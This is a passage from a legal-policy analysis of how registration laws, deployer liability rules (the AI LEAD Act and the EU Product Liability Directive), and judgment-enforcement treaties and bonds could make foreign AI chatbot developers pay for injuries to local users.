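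A registration law can avoid most of that difficulty because a store can check in seconds whether a developer is registered. The law could require stores to remove an unregistered developer's app after a regulator has warned the developer and a judge has approved the order, and it could penalize stores that refuse.

Congress put this kind of pressure on app stores in 2024, when it set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for distributing TikTok under Chinese control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), and Apple and Google removed the app just before the deadline. They restored it weeks later, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. The Court relied heavily on national security, so a law that removed a chatbot because its developer had not registered would be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. It would help to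 give developers a warning period and to restore their apps quickly once they register.

Removing an app does not close the developer's website, as the Garante found. Payments are a better target for Company L. Congress targeted payments to offshore casinos in a 2006 law, which led to rules requiring banks and card networks to adopt procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling sites. Company L takes in about $2.5 million a month. A law could order app stores and card processors to hold that money until the company registers, then release it to the company. Subscribers could keep using the chatbot meanwhile, and the company would probably register within weeks unless the condition cost more than the market was worth.

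Holding payments would achieve nothing against a free service like DeepSeek's. The remaining step is to order internet providers to block the site, as Brazil did with X. A block also cuts off ordinary users, so it makes sense only for a developer that has refused to register after harming people or defying a court.

### Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act

Some foreign developers' only local customers are businesses. Suppose Company M, based abroad, sells online access to its AI model, and a local tutoring company uses the model to build an app that gives a child dangerous advice. The child's family has never heard of Company M, but they know the tutoring company and can easily serve it with court papers.

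The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, normally protects a deployer that merely licenses an AI system. But if the developer is missing from the case because the court has no power over it, it has run out of money, or it "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm," the deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed under Section 302. The tutoring company could then owe damages for a defect in Company M's model even if it had used the model carefully and exactly as Company M intended.

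The court must dismiss the tutoring company from the case, if it asks, when all of these are true:

- Company M is a party and the court has jurisdiction over it.
- Company M is not insolvent or otherwise unable to pay any likely judgment.
- The tutoring company is not liable in its own right, for example because it deliberately misused the model.

This gives the tutoring company a strong reason to find Company M and bring it into court, which helps the family. But the test covers only Company M's ability to pay, not its willingness. A rich developer could appear, get its customer dismissed from the case, lose and then refuse to pay. The family might be able to sue the tutoring company again, because the bill pauses its four-year time limit during the first case. The family would then argue that Company M "cannot otherwise be made to answer." A better rule would suspend the claim against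 the deployer instead of dismissing it, and end it only when the developer pays or provides security.

A tutoring company that pays in Company M's place may recover the money, including its legal fees, from Company M. That right is of little use if the tutoring company, like the family, cannot reach Company M. But the tutoring company can bargain before anyone is hurt. It can insist on a local bank guarantee or withhold part of what it owes for access to the model.

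Other parts of section 302 need redrafting. If both companies are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm its own conduct caused. This is contradictory, because joint and several liability normally lets the claimant collect the whole sum from either company. The definition of a deployer also includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, so someone who asked a foreign chatbot to write a neighborhood newsletter could be liable for the chatbot's defects if the text defamed a neighbor. The stand-in rule should apply only to businesses.

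The bill also misses an opportunity by not linking section 302 to its own registry. A developer can comply fully with Title IV, remain outside the court's jurisdiction and leave its customers liable. Congress could add:

> A deployer is not liable under this section if, when the harm occurred, the developer was registered under this Act, had consented to suit, and had provided security for payment.

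Local businesses would then ask for proof of registration before buying a model, and Company M would lose customers until it registered. The security matters because without it, the family might lose a local defendant that could pay and be left with a registered one that would not.

### Europe's order of liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, also makes local companies answer for foreign ones. It covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states implement it through national laws, which may not be stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it.

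An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer, which for software means the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative are liable too, and the claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer is out of reach. If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the fulfillment provider, a company that does work such as storing and packing goods, is liable. If the claimant cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule covers an online marketplace that leads consumers to think it is the seller. A company that pays can seek the money from the others under national law.

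The order was designed so that victims can always find somebody in the EU to claim from, according to EUbusiness. It works well for an exercise bike but leaves a gap for Company L. When a French user subscribes on Company L's own website, there is no importer, distributor or warehouse, so the user can claim only from Company L unless it has appointed a representative. An app store in the chain might avoid liability by naming an EU company that is liable, or by making clear that someone else supplies the app. The directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation funds for victims who cannot collect from anyone.

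The directive also recreates an advantage for developers that ignore the duty to appoint a representative. A developer that complies gives claimants a local company to sue, and it pays more because the representative will want payment for that risk. Reed Smith advises representatives to review the terms of their mandates and their access to evidence in light of the new liability. An EU government can offset the advantage by enforcing the duty, as the Dutch authority did with Locatefamily.com.

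The tutoring company's liability under the directive depends on what it did with the model. A school that uses a finished foreign system is not on the directive's list of liable parties. A company that builds its own app on Company M's model is the app's manufacturer, and is liable for a defect in the model because it chose to include the model. It is liable even if it was not at fault, and its terms of service cannot exclude the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it does not cover reputational harm.

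### What this costs a small deployer

Suppose the tutoring company has 5,000 pupils who each pay $200 a year, and keeps a tenth of its $1 million revenue as profit. A single $2 million award would take 20 years of profit and end the business. If one such company in a thousand faced an award that size each year, the average cost per company would be $2,000 a year. Insurance could let the company pay a manageable premium instead of risking ruin, provided that insurers are willing to cover harm from an AI model they know little about.

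A stand-in defendant would also have trouble disproving a defect. The EU directive lets a court presume that a product was defective when the claimant shows this is likely and technical complexity makes full proof too hard. The defendant may rebut the presumption, but the tutoring company doesn't have Company M's training and test records and knows little more about the design than the family does.

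These costs are the strongest argument against shifting liability, and small businesses would feel them most. A large hospital chain can negotiate guarantees from a foreign developer, while a tutoring company usually accepts the standard terms. But the child is even less able to bear the loss, and had no say in choosing the model. A legislature can address both concerns by limiting a small deployer's liability to what insurance would reasonably cover, and removing it entirely when the developer has registered and provided security.

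### Publishers of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The publisher cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Most of the remedies for developers like Company L therefore fail. There may be no app to remove or payments to hold. A hosting site can delete the files, but anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. An order against publication would also raise free-speech objections in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether courts would treat a model's parameters the same way.

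Treating publication as consent is also hard to defend. A researcher who posts a model for the whole world has not aimed it at any one state, and *Nicastro* suggests that a state court would need more than a worldwide release to have jurisdiction. If every country adopted such a rule, uploading a model would count as consent to be sued in all of them.

The AI LEAD Act makes no exception for people who give a system away, since its broad definition of a developer includes them. A developer is not liable without fault for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification," but the bill excludes from that term changes that the developer authorized or should have expected. Open-weight publishers usually invite people to modify their models, so they could rarely use that defense. Even so, they would be liable only for defects present when they released the model. In practice, most publishers abroad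 would be out of reach of local courts, and section 302 would pass their liability to the local business that ran the model.

The EU takes a more careful approach, with a directive that exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the directive's introductory notes, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. A company that gives a model away to win customers for a paid service would probably struggle to claim the exemption.

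A registration law can make a similar distinction by covering anyone who runs an AI system for local users or sells them access to it, but not people who only publish model files. DeepSeek has published models but also runs a chatbot, so it would have to register whatever rule applied to the models. A university laboratory that released a model and ran no service would not have to register. Without that exemption, the laboratory would have to pay for an agent in every country with such a law, and many laboratories would presumably stop publishing models or block downloads from those countries.

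Under the exemption, some victims can sue only a local business that may have no money. Company L could also evade registration by publishing its model and letting a related company run the chatbot. The law should therefore treat companies under common control as one developer. An unrelated business that runs the model should have to register, even if it is also abroad. If it refuses, the government can hold its subscription payments just as it could hold Company L's.

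## Collecting on a judgment against a registered developer

Company L has few local assets, so a $12 million judgment is worth little to the resident unless a court where the company keeps its money will enforce it. The Constitution requires US states to honor each other's judgments, so a developer from another state gains no protection by keeping its money at home. A foreign court has no such duty unless a treaty or its own law creates one, and it normally decides by its own standards whether the first court had jurisdiction over the company. The resident may therefore have to establish jurisdiction twice, the second time under foreign law.

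### The Hague Judgments Convention

HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention, is the main worldwide treaty on the subject. Its members must enforce one another's civil judgments without reconsidering the merits, and may refuse only for reasons it lists.

The Hague Judgments Convention took effect in September 2023 and has few members. By September 2026, its members were the EU (without Denmark), Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra, according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified. China, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Brazil have not signed. An American resident therefore cannot use the Convention. A French resident with a judgment against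 a British chatbot company can, if the lawsuit began on or after July 1, 2025, when the Convention took effect for the United Kingdom.

The Convention excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property. These exclusions cover much of the AI litigation so far, including the film studios' case against MiniMax, the news publishers' cases against OpenAI in Ontario and Delhi, and any privacy suit like the one against Shopify. The Convention also excludes administrative matters, so a regulator could not use it to collect a fine for failing to register.

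A claim that a chatbot caused an injury is covered. If the resident also sued over misuse of intimate conversations, the French judge should award separate sums for the injury and the privacy breach, so that a British court can enforce the injury award on its own.

### Whether registering counts as an agreement

Even a covered judgment qualifies only if it meets one of the thirteen grounds in article 5. Six concern matters such as land, trusts, counterclaims and individual defendants, and the other seven could apply to a developer. Suppose Company L is British and has registered in France, where the resident won the case.

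| Ground in article 5 | Whether it covers Company L |
| --- | --- |
| (a) The defendant is based where the claimant sued | No. A French subsidiary would qualify, but its British parent would not. |
| (d) The claim arose from a local branch or agency | Probably not. A law firm that only receives papers does none of the business that caused the injury. |
| (e) The defendant expressly accepted jurisdiction during the lawsuit | Not by registering, which happened earlier. |
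| (f) The defendant argued the merits without objecting to jurisdiction | Doubtful if it had already consented. |
| (g) The claim is about a contract performed there | Yes for a dispute over the subscription, but probably not for careless design. |
| (j) An act there directly caused death, physical injury or damage to tangible property | Uncertain. |
| (m) A written, non-exclusive agreement names the court | Only if registration is an "agreement". |

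Ground (j) covers claims for physical injury, but it depends on where the developer acted, not where the harm occurred. Company L would argue that it acted in Britain, where it designed and trained the chatbot. The resident would answer that the harmful act was sending the replies to a phone in France. A resident whose injury is purely psychological could not use ground (j).

Ground (f) does not apply if an objection to jurisdiction would evidently have failed under local law, and this exception works against consent by registration. Once Company L has signed a binding consent, any objection would evidently fail. The company could then defend the case in Paris, lose, and argue in London that it never had a real chance to object.

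The resident could argue that the registration form satisfies ground (m), the only one left, because it is in writing, names the courts, and gives Company L access to the market in return for its promise. The Convention defines an exclusive agreement as one "concluded by two or more parties" but does not define the non-exclusive kind. Company L would reply that any agreement needs a second party, and that it made no promise to the resident. It could also point to ground (e), which covers one-sided consent but accepts it only if given during the lawsuit. Company L's reading seems slightly better, but the Convention is too new for courts to have settled the question.

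A legislature can avoid the question by requiring the developer to put the promise in its terms of service, so that Company L and the resident have a written agreement with each other. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025) explains that the Convention covers judgments from courts named in non-exclusive clauses and in asymmetric ones, which restrict one side's choice of court more than the other's. An older Hague treaty covers exclusive clauses but not consumer contracts.

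That would not help an injured person who never used the chatbot and so never accepted its terms. For that person, the law could use ground (e) by having the developer's agent accept jurisdiction in each case:

A registered developer must promise in its terms of service that any user may sue it in this country's courts for injury the system causes. It must also authorize its agent to file a written acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in each case that the registration consent covers.

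A British judge might doubt whether the acceptance was really Company L's own, because French law dictated it. But Company L would have signed the agent's authority, and the agent would have filed the acceptance during the lawsuit, as ground (e) requires.

### How Company L could still resist

A court may still refuse to enforce a judgment that meets a ground in article 5 if the lawsuit breached an agreement to sue in another country. If Company L's terms send every dispute to the English courts, an English judge may hold the resident to that clause even if French law treats it as void. The registration law should therefore require developers to remove such clauses from their terms.

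A court may also refuse to enforce the judgment if the defendant did not learn of the lawsuit in time to prepare a defense. This objection is weak if the papers were delivered to an agent that Company L chose and the agent forwarded them. If the company does not appear, the resident must produce proof that it was notified, so the agent should have to issue a dated receipt.

Company L could sue before the resident does, asking an English court to declare that it is not liable. If it did so and the dispute was closely connected with England, an English court could postpone or refuse enforcement of the French judgment. A resident who negotiates for months before filing risks giving the company time to do this.

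A court may refuse to enforce the part of an award that does not compensate for actual loss. If $4 million of the $12 million were punitive damages, the resident might recover only the other $8 million abroad. Article 15 lets claimants rely on a country's ordinary law where it is more generous than the Convention.

### England's ordinary rules

An American resident suing a British developer has only the ordinary common law to rely on when enforcing a judgment in England. Its best-known modern application is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Adams and Others v. Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990). Cape was an English company whose subsidiaries mined asbestos in South Africa and sold some of it to a factory in Texas. A first group of 462 claimants, mostly current or former factory workers, sued in 1974 and settled for $20 million, of which Cape and its subsidiaries paid more than $5 million.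 When another 206 people sued, Cape did not appear and planned to contest enforcement in England. The Texas court awarded the claimants over $15 million.

The English courts refused to enforce the award. They treat a foreign company as present in a country only if it has run its own business there from a fixed place for more than a minimal time, through its own staff or a representative. Cape's American marketing subsidiary ran its own business and could not sign contracts for Cape. By this test, Company L would not be present in a US state where it had 400,000 subscribers but no office, even if it had named a law firm to receive court papers.

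The claimants also argued that Cape had accepted the Texas court's power by taking part in the first settlement. The trial judge held that this did not extend to the second group's lawsuits. He thought a company could bind itself by clearly stating that it was willing to be sued, if the claimant then acted on that statement. A signed registration consent fits that description well, and a resident who chooses the local court because of the consent has acted on it.

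The Court of Appeal also held that the Texas award breached English standards of justice because no judge had assessed each person's loss. The Texas judge had fixed an average of $75,000 per claimant, and the claimants' lawyers then sorted their clients into four bands from $37,000 to $120,000. A resident who wins because Company L fails to appear should still ask the judge to hear evidence and give reasons for the amount.

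Whether consent must be express remained in dispute until the Privy Council's *Vizcaya Partners Limited v Picard and another* (2016). The Privy Council is a London court that hears final appeals from some British territories and Commonwealth countries, and English judges usually follow its rulings on shared legal principles. Vizcaya was an investment fund that invested in Bernard Madoff's fraudulent New York business and withdrew $180 million before the fraud came to light. The trustee recovering money for Madoff's victims obtained a New York judgment for that sum and tried to enforce it in Gibraltar, where $74 million of the money was.

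Vizcaya had not appeared in New York. The trustee relied on Vizcaya's contract with Madoff's firm, which was governed by New York law and treated as made there. The Privy Council held that these terms did not amount to consent to the New York courts' jurisdiction. Consent need not be contractual and may be implied, but it must be real. A court cannot infer it merely because the parties made or performed a contract in a country or chose that country's law, or because that country's courts had jurisdiction under their own law.

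*Copin v Adamson* (1875) is especially relevant to a registration law. An English shareholder owed money on shares in a bankrupt French company. The company's statutes sent disputes to the French courts and allowed service at an official's office in France. The English court held that these terms bound the shareholder even if he had never read them. A majority of the lower court rejected a second argument that relied only on French legislation to the same effect.

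If Company L signed a consent form, it would be in much the same position as the shareholder bound by the company's statutes. A rule that treats an unregistered launch as consent resembles the second argument, so an English court would probably not enforce a judgment that depended on that rule. Registration laws that mention only service of process are also risky. In *Blohn v Desser* (1961), an English judge thought that a woman listed as a partner in Vienna's commercial register had impliedly agreed with the public to be sued there. The Privy Council considered that decision wrong. A state like Minnesota, whose courts infer consent from the appointment of an agent, should not expect English courts to do the same.

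Canadian courts are more generous to foreign claimants. They ask whether the foreign court had a real and substantial connection with the dispute or the defendant. An injury to a local user of a chatbot sold locally would probably meet that test even if the developer had not registered.

### China's reciprocity test

Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or, where none applies, on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that the other country would enforce Chinese judgments. As of April 2026, the law firm directory Legal 500 counted 37 countries whose treaties with China covered judgments. They include France, Italy, Spain and Brazil, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

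For decades, claimants from countries without a treaty with China had little hope of enforcing their judgments there. In a 1994 case, a Chinese court, on instructions from the Supreme People's Court, refused to enforce a Japanese judgment. Reciprocity then required proof that the other country had already enforced a Chinese judgment, as the introduction to the *Conference Summary of the Symposium on Foreign-Related Commercial and Maritime Trials* explains, so each country could wait for the other to enforce first.

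In that summary, issued in January 2022, the Supreme People's Court adopted three easier tests. A claimant need only show that the other country's law would allow enforcement of Chinese judgments, that the two countries have reached an understanding, or that one of them has made a diplomatic commitment. The Shanghai Maritime Court used the first test to recognize English judgments, and a Beijing court used it to enforce a South Korean trademark judgment. A Wuhan court had enforced a California judgment in 2017 under the older approach.

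These examples are encouraging, but they do not show how often claimants succeed. The *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2026) covers 120 cases between China and 26 other countries and regions. It includes Chinese judgments taken abroad as well as foreign ones taken to China, and it omits divorces. There is no deadline for a decision. In a reciprocity case, the trial court must send its draft ruling to a higher court. If the higher court agrees with the draft, it passes it to the Supreme People's Court, and the claimant cannot collect until that court replies.

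To meet China's jurisdiction test for foreign judgments, the foreign court must have had power under its own law, and the dispute must have had an "appropriate connection" with that court. *Thus Spoke Chinese Judges on Foreign Judgments Recognition and Enforcement* (Yu, 2024) describes this test as a hybrid of two models that the drafters considered. A signed consent helps meet the first requirement, and an injury to a local user should meet the second. A judgment that a Paris user won in Pennsylvania would probably fail the second requirement, even if Pennsylvania's consent law was valid, so general jurisdiction would often produce judgments that nobody could collect in China.

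Company L's terms of service could be a greater obstacle than jurisdiction. China treats a foreign court as lacking power if the parties had agreed that only another court could hear the dispute. An arbitration clause has a similar effect. In *Sunvalley Solar v Baoding Tianwei Solarfilms*, a Chinese court refused to enforce an American judgment against a company that had not appeared, because the parties had a valid arbitration agreement and the company's absence did not waive it. A registration form should therefore include an express waiver of both kinds of clause for the claims it covers. In the United States, only Congress can safely require developers to waive arbitration.

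Service on a local agent avoids China's ban on sending court papers there by post or email. The Chinese court will still check whether Company L received a lawful summons and a reasonable chance to be heard, which is another reason to send the duplicate set of papers through the Hague Service Convention. The resident then has two years to apply to the Chinese court. Once the court accepts the application, the resident can ask it to freeze Company L's assets, but must provide security. The court may refuse any part of the damages that clearly exceeds the actual loss.

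### Collecting from American developers

A Korean or French user of an American chatbot would have to collect in the United States, where each state has its own rules. New York's statute recognizes a foreign court's jurisdiction over a company if the claim arose from the business of an office the company had in that country, or if the company agreed before the lawsuit to submit to that court. Judges may also recognize other grounds. Consent by registration should count for more in New York than under the Hague Judgments Convention.

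Developers may try to cancel an agent's authority once a lawsuit looks likely. According to a Fifth Circuit opinion, this failed for a defendant named Cohen, who opposed enforcement of an English judgment in Texas. The contract appointing the agent did not let Cohen revoke the authority unilaterally, so the trial judge treated service on the agent as adequate notice. A registration law should likewise keep an agent's appointment in force until a successor has accepted the role.

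### Bonds, insurance, local assets and guarantees

All these routes take time and may fail, so a condition that puts money within the local court's reach is more reliable.

A bond is a promise by a surety, usually an insurer or bank, to pay claimants up to a fixed sum if the developer does not. If the surety charged 2 percent a year, a $5 million bond would cost Company L $100,000 a year, or 25 cents for each local user. A cash deposit of the same size would cost it $250,000 a year at 5 percent interest. After paying a claim, the surety will seek repayment from Company L, and it may demand collateral if it expects the same trouble collecting abroad that the resident would have.

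**Insurance.** A policy can cover much larger losses for the same money, but insurers can refuse claims if the customer hid facts, reported late or acted deliberately. American trucking law addresses this with a policy endorsement that makes the insurer pay an injured member of the public even where it could refuse the carrier. The insurer can then recover the money from the carrier. Federal rules dating from the 1980s also require most for-hire interstate carriers of ordinary freight in larger trucks to have at least $750,000 of cover for each accident, and carriers of the most dangerous cargoes to have at least $5 million.

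Under the trucking rules, the minimum coverage depends on the danger of the cargo. An AI law could similarly require more coverage for a companion chatbot than for a film-recommendation program, regardless of how much each earns. It should also raise its minimum with inflation, because a fixed amount loses value. The $750,000 trucking minimum was worth more than $2 million in today's money in the mid-1980s.

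**Local assets.** A developer could instead prove that it keeps property or cash locally. This costs little if it already has an office there, but the developer can sell the property or move the cash, and its lenders may have a prior claim to either. The law should require a minimum balance in a local account, which the developer cannot withdraw without the regulator's permission.

If a local subsidiary registers, its foreign parent can guarantee in writing that it will pay judgments against the subsidiary. If the parent refuses to pay, the resident may have to enforce the guarantee abroad. Enforcement is easier if the guarantee names the local court, because it is then plainly a written agreement to use that court. A guarantee from a bank with a local branch is much better, since the resident can sue the bank locally.

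Cape later set up a fund of its own, as *Cape Intermediate Holdings Limited v Peter D. Protopapas* (High Court of England and Wales, 2024) describes. By 2006 the group faced so many claims from people its asbestos had made ill in Britain that it risked insolvency. With the court's approval, it put money into a separate subsidiary that could use the money only to pay these claimants. An independent trustee company holds special voting rights to protect the fund, and Cape must top up the fund after regular reviews, within limits set by Cape's cash resources. By late 2024 the fund had paid out £60 million and received about £45 million in top-ups. If it runs low, it can reduce payments until it recovers.

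A regulator could copy the Cape scheme's ring-fencing and its reviews, which adjust the fund to actual claims. But the scheme excludes people injured in the United States, who must still try to enforce their claims against Cape itself. A foreign developer's voluntary fund might exclude local residents in the same way, so the registration law should specify who can claim.

### What each condition is worth to the resident

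A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how much each condition could add. Suppose the resident deserves to win $12 million, and without registration there is a 60 percent chance the court accepts jurisdiction and a 50 percent chance service succeeds. Suppose also that the resident can collect only 10 percent of any judgment, or $1.2 million, which is about two weeks of Company L's local subscription payments.

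The expected recovery is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $12 million, or $0.36 million. Naming an agent makes service certain and doubles the figure to $0.72 million. Adding consent makes jurisdiction certain and raises it to $1.2 million. With a $5 million bond as well, the resident collects the bond and 10 percent of the remaining $7 million, for a total of $5.7 million.

The second column below repeats the calculation for a developer with ample local assets, from which the resident can collect 90 percent.

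| Condition | 10% collectable | 90% collectable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.36 million | $3.24 million |
| Agent only | $0.72 million | $6.48 million |
| Agent and consent | $1.2 million | $10.8 million |
| Agent, consent and $5 million bond | $5.7 million | $11.3 million |
| $5 million bond only | $1.71 million | $3.39 million |

A bond by itself is worth more to the resident than an agent and consent together if the developer has few local assets. If the developer has ample assets, the bond is worth about half as much as an agent by itself, and adding it to the other two conditions gains the resident only $0.5 million. On these inputs, an agent and consent together are worth more than the bond once the resident can collect about 15 percent of the judgment. Waiving the bond for developers that can pay would therefore cost claimants little, and it also suits the Commerce Clause.

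The table probably understates two inputs, the chance that a court accepts jurisdiction without consent and the share of a judgment that can be collected with it. Company L has 400,000 local users, so a court might accept jurisdiction nine times in ten even without consent, and consent would then add only $0.12 million to what the resident can expect with an agent. But signed consent can also make a judgment easier to enforce abroad. If it raised the collectable share from 10 to 30 percent, the resident could expect $3.6 million with an agent and consent, three times the figure in the table, and the bond would bring the total to $7.1 million.

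The calculation also leaves out legal costs, delay and the chance that the resident loses on the merits. If the resident had an even chance of proving that the chatbot caused the injury, every figure would halve and their ranking would stay the same.

Several claims at once would change the results more. If three residents each won $12 million and split one $5 million bond equally, each would collect about $2.7 million instead of $5.7 million. Trucking's insurance minimums apply to each accident, so a payout for one crash does not reduce the coverage for the next. An AI law could similarly set its minimum per injured person, with a higher annual total, and require the developer to restore the bond after any payout before it can continue selling.
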